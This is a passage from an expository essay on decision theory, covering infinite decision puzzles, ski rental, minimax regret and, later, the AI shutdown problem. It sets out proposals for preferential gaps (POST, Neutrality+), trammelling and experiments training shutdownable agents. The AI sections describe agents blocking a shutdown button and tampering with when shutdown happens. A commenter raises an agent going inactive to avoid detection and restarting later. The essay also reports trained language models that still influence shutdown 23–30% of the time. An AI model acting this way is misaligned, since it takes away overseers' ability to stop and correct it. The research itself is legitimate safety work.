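Path independence therefore protects her only if every option on the shortlist stays available, for example because a travel agency lets her keep several free bookings until she pays. Otherwise she needs her memory rule.

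### An endless stack of dollar bills

Not knowing how many choices will come creates a different difficulty, because backward induction has to start from a last choice. In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe an agent who starts with no money beside an endless stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each round, the agent may either take one bill from the top or take several and return to the bank the lowest-numbered bill it holds, which the bank destroys. Taking several means taking four bills in the first round and more in later rounds. The agent does not know how many rounds there will be.

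In *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle*, García Fronti (2008) uses a simpler version in which the larger handful is always three bills. Taking three bills brings a net $2 per round, and taking one brings $1, so after n rounds an agent who always takes three has $2n, while one who always takes a single bill has $n.

Suppose the rounds speed up so that infinitely many fit into an hour. The agent who takes three bills each round returns bill 1 in the first round, bill 2 in the second and bill k in round k. This agent eventually returns every bill, so it has nothing at the end of the hour, while the agent who took one bill each round has the whole stack.

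According to García Fronti, Machina objected that the puzzle's rules do not determine what the agent has at the end of the hour, and Pulier objected that the infinite sum of gains is not well defined. Barrett and Arntzenius replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that both objections misunderstand the puzzle, which relies on where each bill goes, something one can trace, rather than on adding up the agent's wealth. They also give a version in which each extra bill is worth less than the one before, so that the total value stays finite.

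If the number of rounds is finite but unknown, the puzzle disappears. Taking three bills is better for every finite number of rounds, so the agent doesn't need to know the number, give it a probability, or reason back from a known last round.

The problem returns if the agent thinks the series might be endless. Taking three bills in each of the first N rounds and one bill in each round after that does well whether the series is finite or endless, since only N bills go back. A larger N is always at least as good, and it is better if a finite series may last longer than N rounds. So no N is best, and an agent that puts off the switch to single bills forever is left with nothing if the series is endless.

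### Where the endless reasoning goes wrong

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) retell the puzzle with a man who receives ten roubles in each round and burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. They attribute his loss to judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Taken alone, the first offer brings him nine roubles. But if he accepts infinitely many later offers, he will burn every rouble he receives, so the first offer brings him nothing.

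Chance can produce the same result for an agent that maximizes expected value. For example, a stranger will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers an endless list of bets on when that will happen. Each bet after the first loses if tails comes on a particular toss and wins a little over twice as much if it comes on the next one.

| | Tails first on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | Expected gain |
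|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | – | – | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | – | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | – | −$10 | +$21 | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 | – | – | −$22 | $0.0625 |
| All bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | |

Bet 4 also wins $45 if tails first comes on toss 4, and so on. Anyone who accepts only the first three bets has a three-quarters chance of losing $1 and a one-in-eight chance of winning $21, which is a good gamble. Anyone who accepts them all loses $1 for certain, even if the coin never lands tails, because bet 1 also loses $1 in that case. A myopic expected-utility maximizer is guaranteed to avoid a sure loss in any finite series of offers, but not in this infinite one.

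Requiring utility to have an upper limit could block these bets, since their stakes have to grow without end. Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not add that requirement, and their next puzzle doesn't need growing stakes. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she does better to take piece 1, whatever she does about the other pieces. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and can still stay, and if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave anyway. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and God expels her.

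If Eve has to decide on all the pieces at once, Satan's inference is invalid. It would be valid if the apple had finitely many pieces and there were no penalty for greed, because some selection would then be best, and any selection without piece 1 could be improved by adding it. With infinitely many pieces, no selection is best, because Eve could improve any finite selection by adding another piece. She should take some large finite number, though no theory can specify which.

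If she decides piece by piece and can bind herself, she may commit to the first million pieces and no others. If she can't bind herself, what she should do depends on how she expects each choice to affect the later ones. If she is sure that taking piece 1 would lead her to take them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on the later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece.

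A plan she is free to abandon doesn't help, because after a million pieces she has every reason to take one more. Even binding herself has to be extremely reliable. If she has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping and taking each later piece, she is practically certain to take infinitely many.

To make their conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do and so should recommend taking the piece. On this view, people like Eve are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

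Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests rejecting the claim that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. The claim also bears on resolute choice. A resolute Eve would stop at a million pieces because she had planned to, so her rule does better than the one Arntzenius and colleagues defend. They could answer that she is choosing against her preference at the next piece, which is the usual objection to resolute choice.

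### When foresight is enough

Some philosophers object that money-pump arguments would condemn sensible preferences in cases like Gustafsson's endless series, where accepting every offer brings a penalty. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that foresight protects expected-utility maximizers, and proves it without needing a last choice:

1. Suppose that rationality requires the agent to accept every offer.
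2. At the first offer, the agent then predicts that it would accept all the later ones.
3. Accepting the first offer would therefore lead to the penalty, while refusing lets it keep what it has.
4. So the agent should refuse the first offer, which contradicts step 1.

This leaves open whether rationality permits accepting every offer. To rule that out, Gustafsson uses a more cautious form of backward induction. It forbids an option if rationally permitted choices after it could lead to a worse result than any the alternative could rationally lead to. It therefore forbids accepting the first offer if the agent would then be rationally permitted to keep accepting forever.

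None of this settles when the agent should stop. It can't just stop at the first opportunity, because the trader could begin by offering to go away for a payment slightly smaller than the penalty. Gustafsson sketches a rule under which the agent acts only for reasons it would still find convincing at the later choices. The agent would still be convinced that it shouldn't pay for what it could keep for free, but not that it should stop after seventeen trades, since nothing makes seventeen better than eighteen. So the agent keeps what it started with and forgoes all the extra money.

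This is a poor result by the standard that Arntzenius and colleagues apply to Eve, because an agent that stops after even one trade does better.

Gustafsson's proof also depends on a refusal ending the trading. But if Eve refuses piece 1, she still has to decide about piece 2. Suppose she predicts that she will take all the other pieces. Refusing the first would then leave her outside the Garden with less apple, so the assumption that she should take every piece leads to no contradiction. The same is true of the endless bets, because each bet has a positive expected gain even for someone who will accept all the others. Foresight protects an expected-utility maximizer if one refusal ends the offers, but it may not if the offers continue.

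Actual series of offers come to an end, and uncertainty about when can make the problem easier. Suppose each offer adds $1 unless it is the last, in which case accepting it costs the agent everything it has gained and another $10. The agent values every dollar equally and thinks each offer has a 5% chance of being the last. With gains of m dollars, accepting one more offer and then stopping is worth

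0.95(m + 1) − 0.05 · 10,

which exceeds m only while m is below 9. So the agent should stop at $9, whereas the endless version had no best place to stop.

### Renting or buying skis

That calculation needed the 5%, and an agent facing unfamiliar offers may have no such figure. Computer scientists study rules that use no probabilities and carry a guarantee however long the series turns out to be. In their standard example, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10, and doesn't know how many days she will ski.

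Someone who knew the number of days, d, would pay d dollars or $10, whichever is smaller. The skier doesn't know d, but she can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If she stops within nine days, she pays the lowest possible amount. If she skis for ten days or more, she pays $9 in rent and $10 for the skis, a total of $19, when buying on the first day would have cost $10. She therefore never pays more than 1.9 times the lowest possible cost.

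No other fixed purchase day has a bound this low. If she buys on day k, she pays a total of k + 9 dollars, and for purchases up to day 10 the worst case is that she never skis again.

| Day of purchase | Highest total cost | Highest ratio to the lowest possible cost | Largest difference from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 10 | $9 |
| 5 | $14 | 2.8 | $9 |
| 10 | $19 | 1.9 | $9 |
| 11 | $20 | 2.0 | $10 |
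| 15 | $24 | 2.4 | $14 |
| Never | No limit | No limit | No limit |

For skis that cost b times the daily rent, where b is a whole number, the best bound is 2 − 1/b. She can lower it by randomizing the day she buys. If she buys on day 8 when a coin lands heads and on day 10 when it lands tails, her average cost is at most 1.8 times the lowest possible, as long as the length of the season doesn't depend on the coin. With the best random rule, the bound approaches about 1.58 as b grows.

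Such a bound limits how badly the skier can do in each possible season, which avoiding sure loss does not. A skier who never buys may pay $100 over a hundred days, ten times what was necessary, but she has not suffered a sure loss, since the season might have lasted only a week. Avoiding sure loss rules out none of the rows in the table.

A good bound doesn't rule out a sure loss either. Suppose the skier follows the best fixed rule but first pays a stranger ten cents for nothing. Her bound rises only from 1.9 to 1.91, since it compares her total cost with what she would have paid with perfect foresight. To rule out such waste, she also needs a test that compares her rule with other rules she could have followed.

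The bound holds for any number of days, but it also assumes that she knows all her options. A new option can break it unless she revises her rule. Suppose that on the fourth morning somebody unexpectedly offers her a used pair for $4. If she ignores the offer and keeps to her rule, she may pay $19 when $7 would have been enough, a ratio of about 2.7. If she accepts, she pays $7 in total, which is at most 1.75 times the lowest possible cost.

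### Regret and newly found options

The last column of the skiing table uses regret, the difference between what an agent gets and the best it could have got in the circumstances. Under the minimax regret rule, an agent chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This requires no probabilities. For the skier, buying on any day from the first to the tenth ties as the best option under this rule.

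Regret seems suited to agents that know little about the future, but the regret of a choice depends on which options the agent counts. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, illustrate this with a delivery robot that has fallen down the stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't, depending on the height of the stairs. The robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box and check. Halpern and Leung then add a fourth option, with twice the gains and losses of carrying on.

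| Option | Utility if one is broken | Utility if ten are broken | Largest regret, original options | Largest regret, new option added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| New option | 20,000 | −20,000 | – | 20,000 |

The robot checks when it has only the original three options, but carries on when the fourth is added. It doesn't choose the new option, but the chance of getting 20,000 makes checking look much worse if only one cupcake is broken. A robot that maximized expected utility, or chose the option with the best worst case, would rank the original three in the same order with or without the fourth.

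The regret rule therefore violates path independence. If the robot first shortlists from the original three options, it keeps only checking. It then chooses checking over the new option, because checking's largest regret is 14,999 and the new option's is 15,001. If it considers all four options at once, it chooses to carry on.

An agent that chooses over time must also decide whether options it has lost still count. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) consider a student whose exam in two days may be hard or easy. The following numbers meet their conditions.

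| Plan | Utility if hard | Utility if easy | Largest regret, day one | Day two, lost plan ignored | Day two, lost plan counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 | – | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

On the first day, the student plans to play and then study. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she ignores that lost option, as separability requires, playing again has the smaller regret, so she puts off studying once more. She would study as she intended if she counted it.

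Halpern and Leung prove that an agent never reverses its plan in this way if it always measures regret against the same list of options and learns nothing new about the world. Their proof uses a condition named after the economist Amartya Sen, which requires that an option chosen from a large set also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The rule meets this condition as long as the list stays fixed. If the student learns something about the exam after the first day, she may reverse her plan even with a fixed list.

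An agent's list of options changes when it discovers new ones, even if it never forgets an old one. Suppose the robot has arranged to check the box, then discovers the option with doubled stakes and pays a fee of 10 to switch to carrying on. It then discovers another option, worth −20,000 if one cupcake is broken and 10,000 if ten are. Apart from the small fees, the largest regret is now 20,000 for carrying on and 14,999 for checking, so the robot pays another 10 to switch back. It has paid 20 to return to its original plan, although it remembered every option and chose neither of the new ones. Remembering past options protects Kay because her preference between two holidays doesn't depend on what else is available, whereas a regret minimizer's preferences do.

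Evidence can reduce this instability. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* gives each hypothesis a weight that falls when the evidence favours another, and the robot multiplies its expected regret under each hypothesis by that weight. Suppose a passer-by truthfully tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The weight of the hypothesis that ten are broken falls from 1 to about 0.39, while the other weight stays at 1. The robot now ranks carrying on above checking whether or not the doubled option is available. If the evidence leaves only one hypothesis, the rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, and new options no longer affect how the robot ranks old ones.

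## Would unforeseen trades make an AI system complete its preferences?

Some researchers want to build AI systems with preferential gaps because the gaps might make the systems willing to shut down. These proposals would fail if the systems closed their gaps to trade better.

Suppose an AI agent will finish 10 jobs if someone presses its shutdown button at noon, and 20 by evening if nobody does. An agent that prefers 20 jobs by evening has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and one that prefers the earlier shutdown has a reason to press the button itself. An indifferent agent has neither reason, but it would prefer to run until evening if it could finish one extra job by then. An agent with a preferential gap between the two outcomes would still have no preference after such a small improvement.

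Thornley has proved a theorem of this kind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out its assumptions, which include transitive preferences, backward induction, and indifference to whether the agent tampered with the button if the results are the same.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers doing 20 jobs before an evening shutdown to doing 19 before an evening shutdown, but has no preference between doing any number before an evening shutdown and any number before a noon shutdown.

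Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Suppose options X and Y both give some chance to every shutdown time in a finite set L, and no chance to any other time. The agent then chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over the times l in L,

where u(X | l) is the utility it expects from X if shutdown comes at l. The chances of the different shutdown times do not appear in the formula, so the agent acts as if it could not affect them. Suppose that blocking the button costs the agent one job but makes a noon shutdown much less likely.

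| | Jobs if shutdown is at noon | Jobs if shutdown is in the evening | Chance of noon shutdown | Expected jobs | Neutrality+ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 90% | 11 | 30 |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 10% | 18 | 28 |

An agent that maximizes expected jobs blocks the shutdown button, while a Neutrality+ agent leaves it alone. But if the Neutrality+ agent came to prefer later shutdowns, it would lose its reason to leave the button alone.

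*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for preferential gaps, but treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which the AI system tries to realize a person's preferences.

### The case for closing the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with preferential gaps can do better by its own preferences if it commits in advance to closing them. In their example, two friends share a pizza and may trade it for another, but either can veto a trade.

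| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Together, the friends behave like a single agent with gaps. This agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but will not trade either of them for anchovy, or anchovy for either of them. The argument runs as follows:

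1. The agent accepts a trade only if it prefers what it would get.
2. It prefers some option B to A, and has a gap between a third option C and each of them. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.
3. Before any offers arrive, it commits to accepting some trades from A to C and some from C to B.
4. It sets the probabilities of accepting these trades so that it ends up with C as often as before.
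5. It now ends up with B more often and A less often, which is an improvement by its original preferences.
6. It has a reason to repeat this until no such trio of options is left. A utility function can then represent its preferences.

A smaller version of the example shows where the gain comes from. The friends start with cheese and receive two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. They can sign a contract under which John stops vetoing trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing trades from anchovy to pepperoni.

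| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Expected utility for each friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 | 19/9 |
| With the contract | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 20/9 |

If half of all offers are pepperoni and each of the other two toppings makes up a quarter, the same contract benefits only John. The friends can fix this by tossing a coin when they sign and having David give up his veto only if it lands heads. They then have anchovy as often as before, and both gain.

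Wentworth and Lorell conclude that nobody can rely on preferential gaps to make AI systems safe without finding a way around this argument.

### What the agent must know about the offers

The first step is the easiest to reject. Petersen points out in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the traders consider only the current offer and keep what they have unless they prefer the new item. Kay would miss the ten-day holiday under the same policy. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality compares whole series of trades, so it can accept anchovy in order to get pepperoni later, without changing its preferences.

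Wentworth objects that the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know in advance which trades will be available. When someone offers the friends anchovy for their mushroom pizza, the friends don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Wentworth also suspects that the small decision trees in the usual counterexamples hide this problem by implicitly assigning zero probability to most possible trades.

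Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain trade as a lottery. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will offer pepperoni once it holds anchovy, and expects to accept such an offer with probability p. Taking the anchovy then amounts to choosing

0.5p · (pepperoni) + (1 − 0.5p) · (anchovy).

The agent compares this lottery with keeping the mushroom pizza and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has no preference between them, it can choose either without ending up with a lottery it ranks below another it could have had.

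Kay values the painting course at five days at the beach on one scale and twenty on the other. She has seven days, and thinks there is a 50% chance that if she takes the course, she can later swap it for ten days. If she plans to make that swap, taking the course is worth 7.5 days on one scale and 15 on the other. Both are more than seven, so she should take it. If the chance is only 25%, the values are 6.25 and 17.5, and her preferences permit either choice.

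Thornley argues that trades the agent has not thought of would not make it complete its preferences. If the agent is aware that a better lottery is available, it will not choose a worse one. If it is unaware, it may choose the worse one, but a trade it has never considered can't lead it to change its preferences.

Unforeseen offers are also a problem for the contract, because the friends can't set its probabilities without knowing how often each offer will come. Suppose they sign the contract for equally likely offers, but pepperoni never comes up and the other two toppings are equally likely. The contract then raises the chance of anchovy from 1/2 to 3/4. David's expected utility rises from 2 to 2.5, but John's falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes the friends share the same beliefs about future offers.

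Thornley's reply therefore refutes the claim that gaps force an agent into avoidable losses. But if an agent with gaps knows how likely the offers are and compares whole policies, it will reject the veto rule, because the contract's pattern of trading is better on both scales. It will then trade much as if it had a complete ranking. More generally, if an agent has finitely many plans and can choose between them at random, any plan or mixture that no other beats on all the agent's scales also maximizes some weighted sum of those scales. In the example with equally likely offers, the contract follows the ranking in the last column of the pizza table, which gives each friend equal weight.

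An agent that has completed its preferences will use the same weights in its next series of trades, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences may use different weights. We therefore can't tell them apart from a single series.

Wentworth and Lorell also see a problem with their traders, who ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They suggest that a designer or a training process might do the planning for a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts this possibility but points out that designers can also choose to create agents with gaps in their preferences. The pressure to close the gaps would then come from how people train the agent, not from the agent's own reasons.

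### Trammelling

Even if an agent never decides to complete its preferences, a rule that prevents losses might gradually have the same effect by shrinking the set of permissible options through repeated choice. Petersen calls this trammelling.

Petersen proves that, in decision trees without chance points, unforeseen choices cause no trammelling as long as they lead only to outcomes that were already available. The agent may still choose freely among all the outcomes it found acceptable at the start.

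New outcomes can cause some trammelling. For example, Petersen's global rule required Kay to keep the course after a surprise offer of six days. Similarly, a POST agent that gives up 20 jobs by evening for 10 by noon must then refuse an unexpected offer of 15 by evening. It therefore reliably chooses the earlier shutdown in this case, although it has no preference between 10 jobs by noon and 15 by evening.

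Petersen proves a limit on this effect for agents with transitive preferences. Suppose the outcomes fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. Then, however many surprises the agent meets, the number of outcomes it can choose freely between never falls below the number of classes.

The proof relies on the best outcome in each class. For a POST agent that can rank any two outcomes with the same shutdown time, the outcomes for each shutdown time form a class, so the gap between the best noon outcome and the best evening outcome always remains. But the agent may rarely have to choose between those two outcomes, and the theorem doesn't limit how often the agent will act as if it preferred one shutdown time to the other.

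The theorem does not cover Kay, because her holidays can't be sorted in this way. She can rank five days against six days and against the course, but she can't rank six days against the course.

### Does the narrowing happen at the start?

Petersen argues that trammelling does not occur when the agent knows the decision tree, or can assign probabilities to every form it might take. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans and carries it out, and its later choices are predictable only because it has already picked. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers water.

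Wentworth objects that this merely "frontloads all the trammelling". If one acceptable plan leads to someone pressing the shutdown button and another leads to nobody pressing it, the agent might pick the second and then stop its operators from interfering. The fact that it could have picked the first plan would not help the operators shut it down.

Petersen answers that picking a plan does not reveal a complete ranking. Suppose an agent chooses B from A, A+ and B, where A+ is an improved A and B is unranked against both. If the agent preferred B, it would have to pick B again next time, but it may pick A+. If it were indifferent between B and A+, it would have to pick a slightly improved B over A+, but it may still pick A+. A complete ranking that fits the first choice can therefore lead to wrong predictions about later ones.

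Petersen adds that, for shutdown, it matters that the agent has no reason to shift probability from one acceptable outcome to another, but agrees that this is not enough to make it accept shutdown. Thornley's other conditions are also needed, and Petersen had not yet formally combined them with Dynamic Strong Maximality.

Another commenter on the same post worries about agents that cross a gap to reach something better. For instance, an agent might go inactive for a while to avoid detection, having arranged to restart itself later under better conditions. An agent that does this has manipulated its own shutdown, but one that refuses misses a gain. In the abstract version, Petersen's rule forbids staying with A when the agent could go through B to A+. Petersen replies that the agent may still stop at B, so no final outcome has become mandatory. This answers the objection that the gap has closed,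 but it does not rule out the manipulation.

### A bargain over the shutdown button

Wentworth describes a more direct way the pizza argument might apply to shutdown. An agent could cause shutdown when an early end is relatively good and prevent it when an early end is relatively bad.

Suppose quiet days and busy days are equally likely.

| | Utility if shutdown is at noon | Utility if shutdown is in the evening |
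|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 10 | 4 |
| Busy day | 4 | 10 |

If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance of a noon shutdown on both quiet and busy days. Its expected utility is 7 given a noon shutdown and 7 given an evening one, for a sum of 14. If it instead makes a noon shutdown almost certain on quiet days and an evening shutdown almost certain on busy days, each figure rises to nearly 10 and the sum to nearly 20. A Neutrality+ agent that chooses its policy before it knows which kind of day it will face would therefore tamper with the button, and would give up almost 3 units of utility a day to do so.

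An agent that decides each morning, after seeing what kind of day it is, has no such reason. On a quiet day the two utilities are 10 and 4 whatever it does to the button, so paying to change the chances only lowers the sum. In this example, a commitment made in advance would remove the gap's protection. Surprises make such a commitment harder to make, because the agent can't plan for a kind of day it has never thought of.

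Thornley's main answer to trammelling is that resisting shutdown usually requires the agent to give something up. In the job-list example, blocking the button leaves the agent with one job fewer whether shutdown comes at noon or in the evening, so it already prefers not to block. Trammelling can turn a gap into a preference, but it can't reverse a preference the agent already has. If the agent gives up nothing by blocking, however, the two sums are equal and it has no preference against blocking. This might be true of an agent with idle time.

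Thornley also argues that trammelling could lead to resistance only if an agent first gave some trajectory no chance and later gave it a positive chance, which competent agents would not normally do. This argument is less convincing for unforeseen options, because an agent whose awareness grows does something very similar. The argument from cost does not depend on this one.

### Would advanced AI avoid every exploitation?

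The claim that AI systems face pressure to close gaps in their preferences is often part of a broader argument. Its premises are that someone can exploit any agent that does not maximize expected utility, and that advanced AI will not be exploitable. Its conclusion is that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects both premises as they stand.

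No one has found a way to inflict a sure loss on an agent merely because it violates continuity, but Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds as a prediction about behaviour, and notes that Thornley disagrees. Bales also doubts that advanced AI would eliminate every such weakness.

An AI system may gain little by completing its preferences. A weakness does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to use it and has the right things to trade. Someone who wants to exploit an AI system can also feed it false information or threaten it, and consistent preferences don't prevent either. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences.

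Completing a system's preferences also takes effort that developers could spend on improving the system in other ways, and maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world takes too much computation. A system that designs a successor may also not want the successor to have more coherent preferences. Bales gives the example of a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as paying for a worse outcome.

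The same applies to gaps. If a POST agent built a successor that preferred to run until evening, the successor might give up a job to delay shutdown. By the original agent's preferences, the delay is no improvement, and losing the job makes the result worse for each shutdown time.

Bales still accepts the weaker claim that the threat of exploitation will push advanced AI towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations it meets often. An agent that regularly trades between the same few options is therefore more likely to complete its preferences over those options than over ones it rarely encounters.

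Avoiding exploitation also does not require an agent to care about everything in the world. A chess program can play at a superhuman level while considering only legal moves, and having no preferences about anything else does not make it lose games. A utility function can cover actions as well as results, so a trading program could rank every legal trade above every illegal one, however profitable the illegal trade. Training may still favour agents that care mainly about results, because developers can measure profit every day while courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

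Preferences about actions offer another way around Thornley's theorem, which assumes that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects people's wishes would care, at least once someone had asked it to shut down. He compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to. According to Thorstad, Thornley thinks it would be hard to train agents to avoid tampering. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train agents specifically against tampering only if the agents were otherwise inclined to cause disasters and ignore requests to stop.

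### Training agents to have gaps

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward designed to produce POST agents. They tested it on simple programs in a single gridworld, a small grid of squares where an agent moves around collecting coins. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested the reward on neural networks in many gridworlds. Each gridworld has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose a short run or a long one.

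The agent plays a series of runs in the same gridworld without being able to remember the earlier ones. For collecting a coin of value c in run i, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the highest total coin value it could collect in a run of that length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and used series of 32 runs. If the agent's first two runs were both long, a third long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. Alternating would work well, but the agent can't remember its previous choice, so the best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in that run.

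Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained a language model on written descriptions of similar choices. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between run lengths. It is 1 when the agent chooses each of two lengths half the time.

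| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C agent | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The PPO and A2C agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents that received an ordinary reward for coins. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept them from fitting the training gridworlds too closely. A neutrality score of 0.75 is well short of an even choice, since an agent that picked one length 79% of the time in every gridworld would score about the same.

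A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a new kind of test, the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened, which a Neutrality+ agent should never do. Cullen and colleagues found that the training greatly reduced this behaviour.

| | Qwen, without the training | Qwen, with it | Llama, without the training | Llama, with it |
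|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is good evidence that training can create a tendency that carries over to a new kind of choice. But the trained models gave something up to influence shutdown with a probability of 23% to 30%, and an agent that faces many such choices would probably do so eventually.

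Random choice also leaves an agent open to the kind of loss Kay suffered. If an agent has 20 jobs by evening, someone could offer to swap them for 10 by noon, and then swap those 10 for 19 by evening. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time has a one-in-four chance of losing a job. It could avoid this by remembering what it gave up, but the training works by hiding its earlier choices from it. Developers would have to give it a memory after training and check that it still chose evenly between shutdown times.

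Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 4, while a neutral one collects 3 on average. If the long-run coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Both agents would still get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total value collected is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, but an agent trained to maximize it would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown.

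The loss is largest when only the agent can extend its run, as in the gridworlds. If people control the button, they can keep a neutral agent running as long as its work is worth having.

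## How trained agents behave when their options change

Researchers train agents to accept shutdown in gridworlds that offer the same few moves throughout. A program that buys supplies or does office work for months will encounter tools, sellers and offers that its designers never listed. Computer scientists have proved some results about learning when new options appear, and more recently have run experiments on language models that make many choices in a row.

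### Searching for actions nobody has listed

The usual model of repeated choice in computer science is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each move. A learning agent may not know the probabilities or rewards at first, but it normally knows which actions exist. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, drop this assumption.

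In one model, an agent knows some actions, suspects that there are more, and can spend a turn exploring, which may reveal a new one. Let D(t) be the probability that attempt t succeeds, given that one action remains to be found and every earlier attempt has failed. D(t) rises with t for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, because each failure rules out a spot. It falls for a mathematician who begins to doubt that the proof she is looking for exists.

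After T attempts, the agent has still missed the action with probability

(1 − D(1)) · (1 − D(2)) · … · (1 − D(T)).

| Attempts | Chance of having missed it if D(t) = 1/20 | If D(t) = 1/(t + 1) | If D(t) = 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63% | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 0.6% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

In the last column, the sum of D over endless attempts is finite, and the agent has an even chance of never finding the action. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee near-best results when the sum is finite, even if the agent is told that exactly one action is missing and what its reward is. When the sum is infinite, as in the other two columns, their algorithm URMAX learns to behave almost as well as possible. It does so in polynomial time if the sum over the first T attempts grows at least as fast as ln T, as it does when D(t) = 1/(t + 1).

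URMAX requires D but not the number of actions that exist. With ten states, a 5% tolerance for failure and D fixed at 1/20, it explores a state 134 times before treating it as having no undiscovered actions. It also treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward. In Hammond's terms, it puts an optimistic value on every cut in the tree.

The guarantee concerns gains missed in the long run, measured by average reward per turn, so a loss of a million dollars in the first year makes no difference over an endless future. It also assumes that an action stays available once the agent has found it, but a friend's offer of ten days at the beach may be gone by the time Kay has finished looking.

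### New actions that resemble old ones

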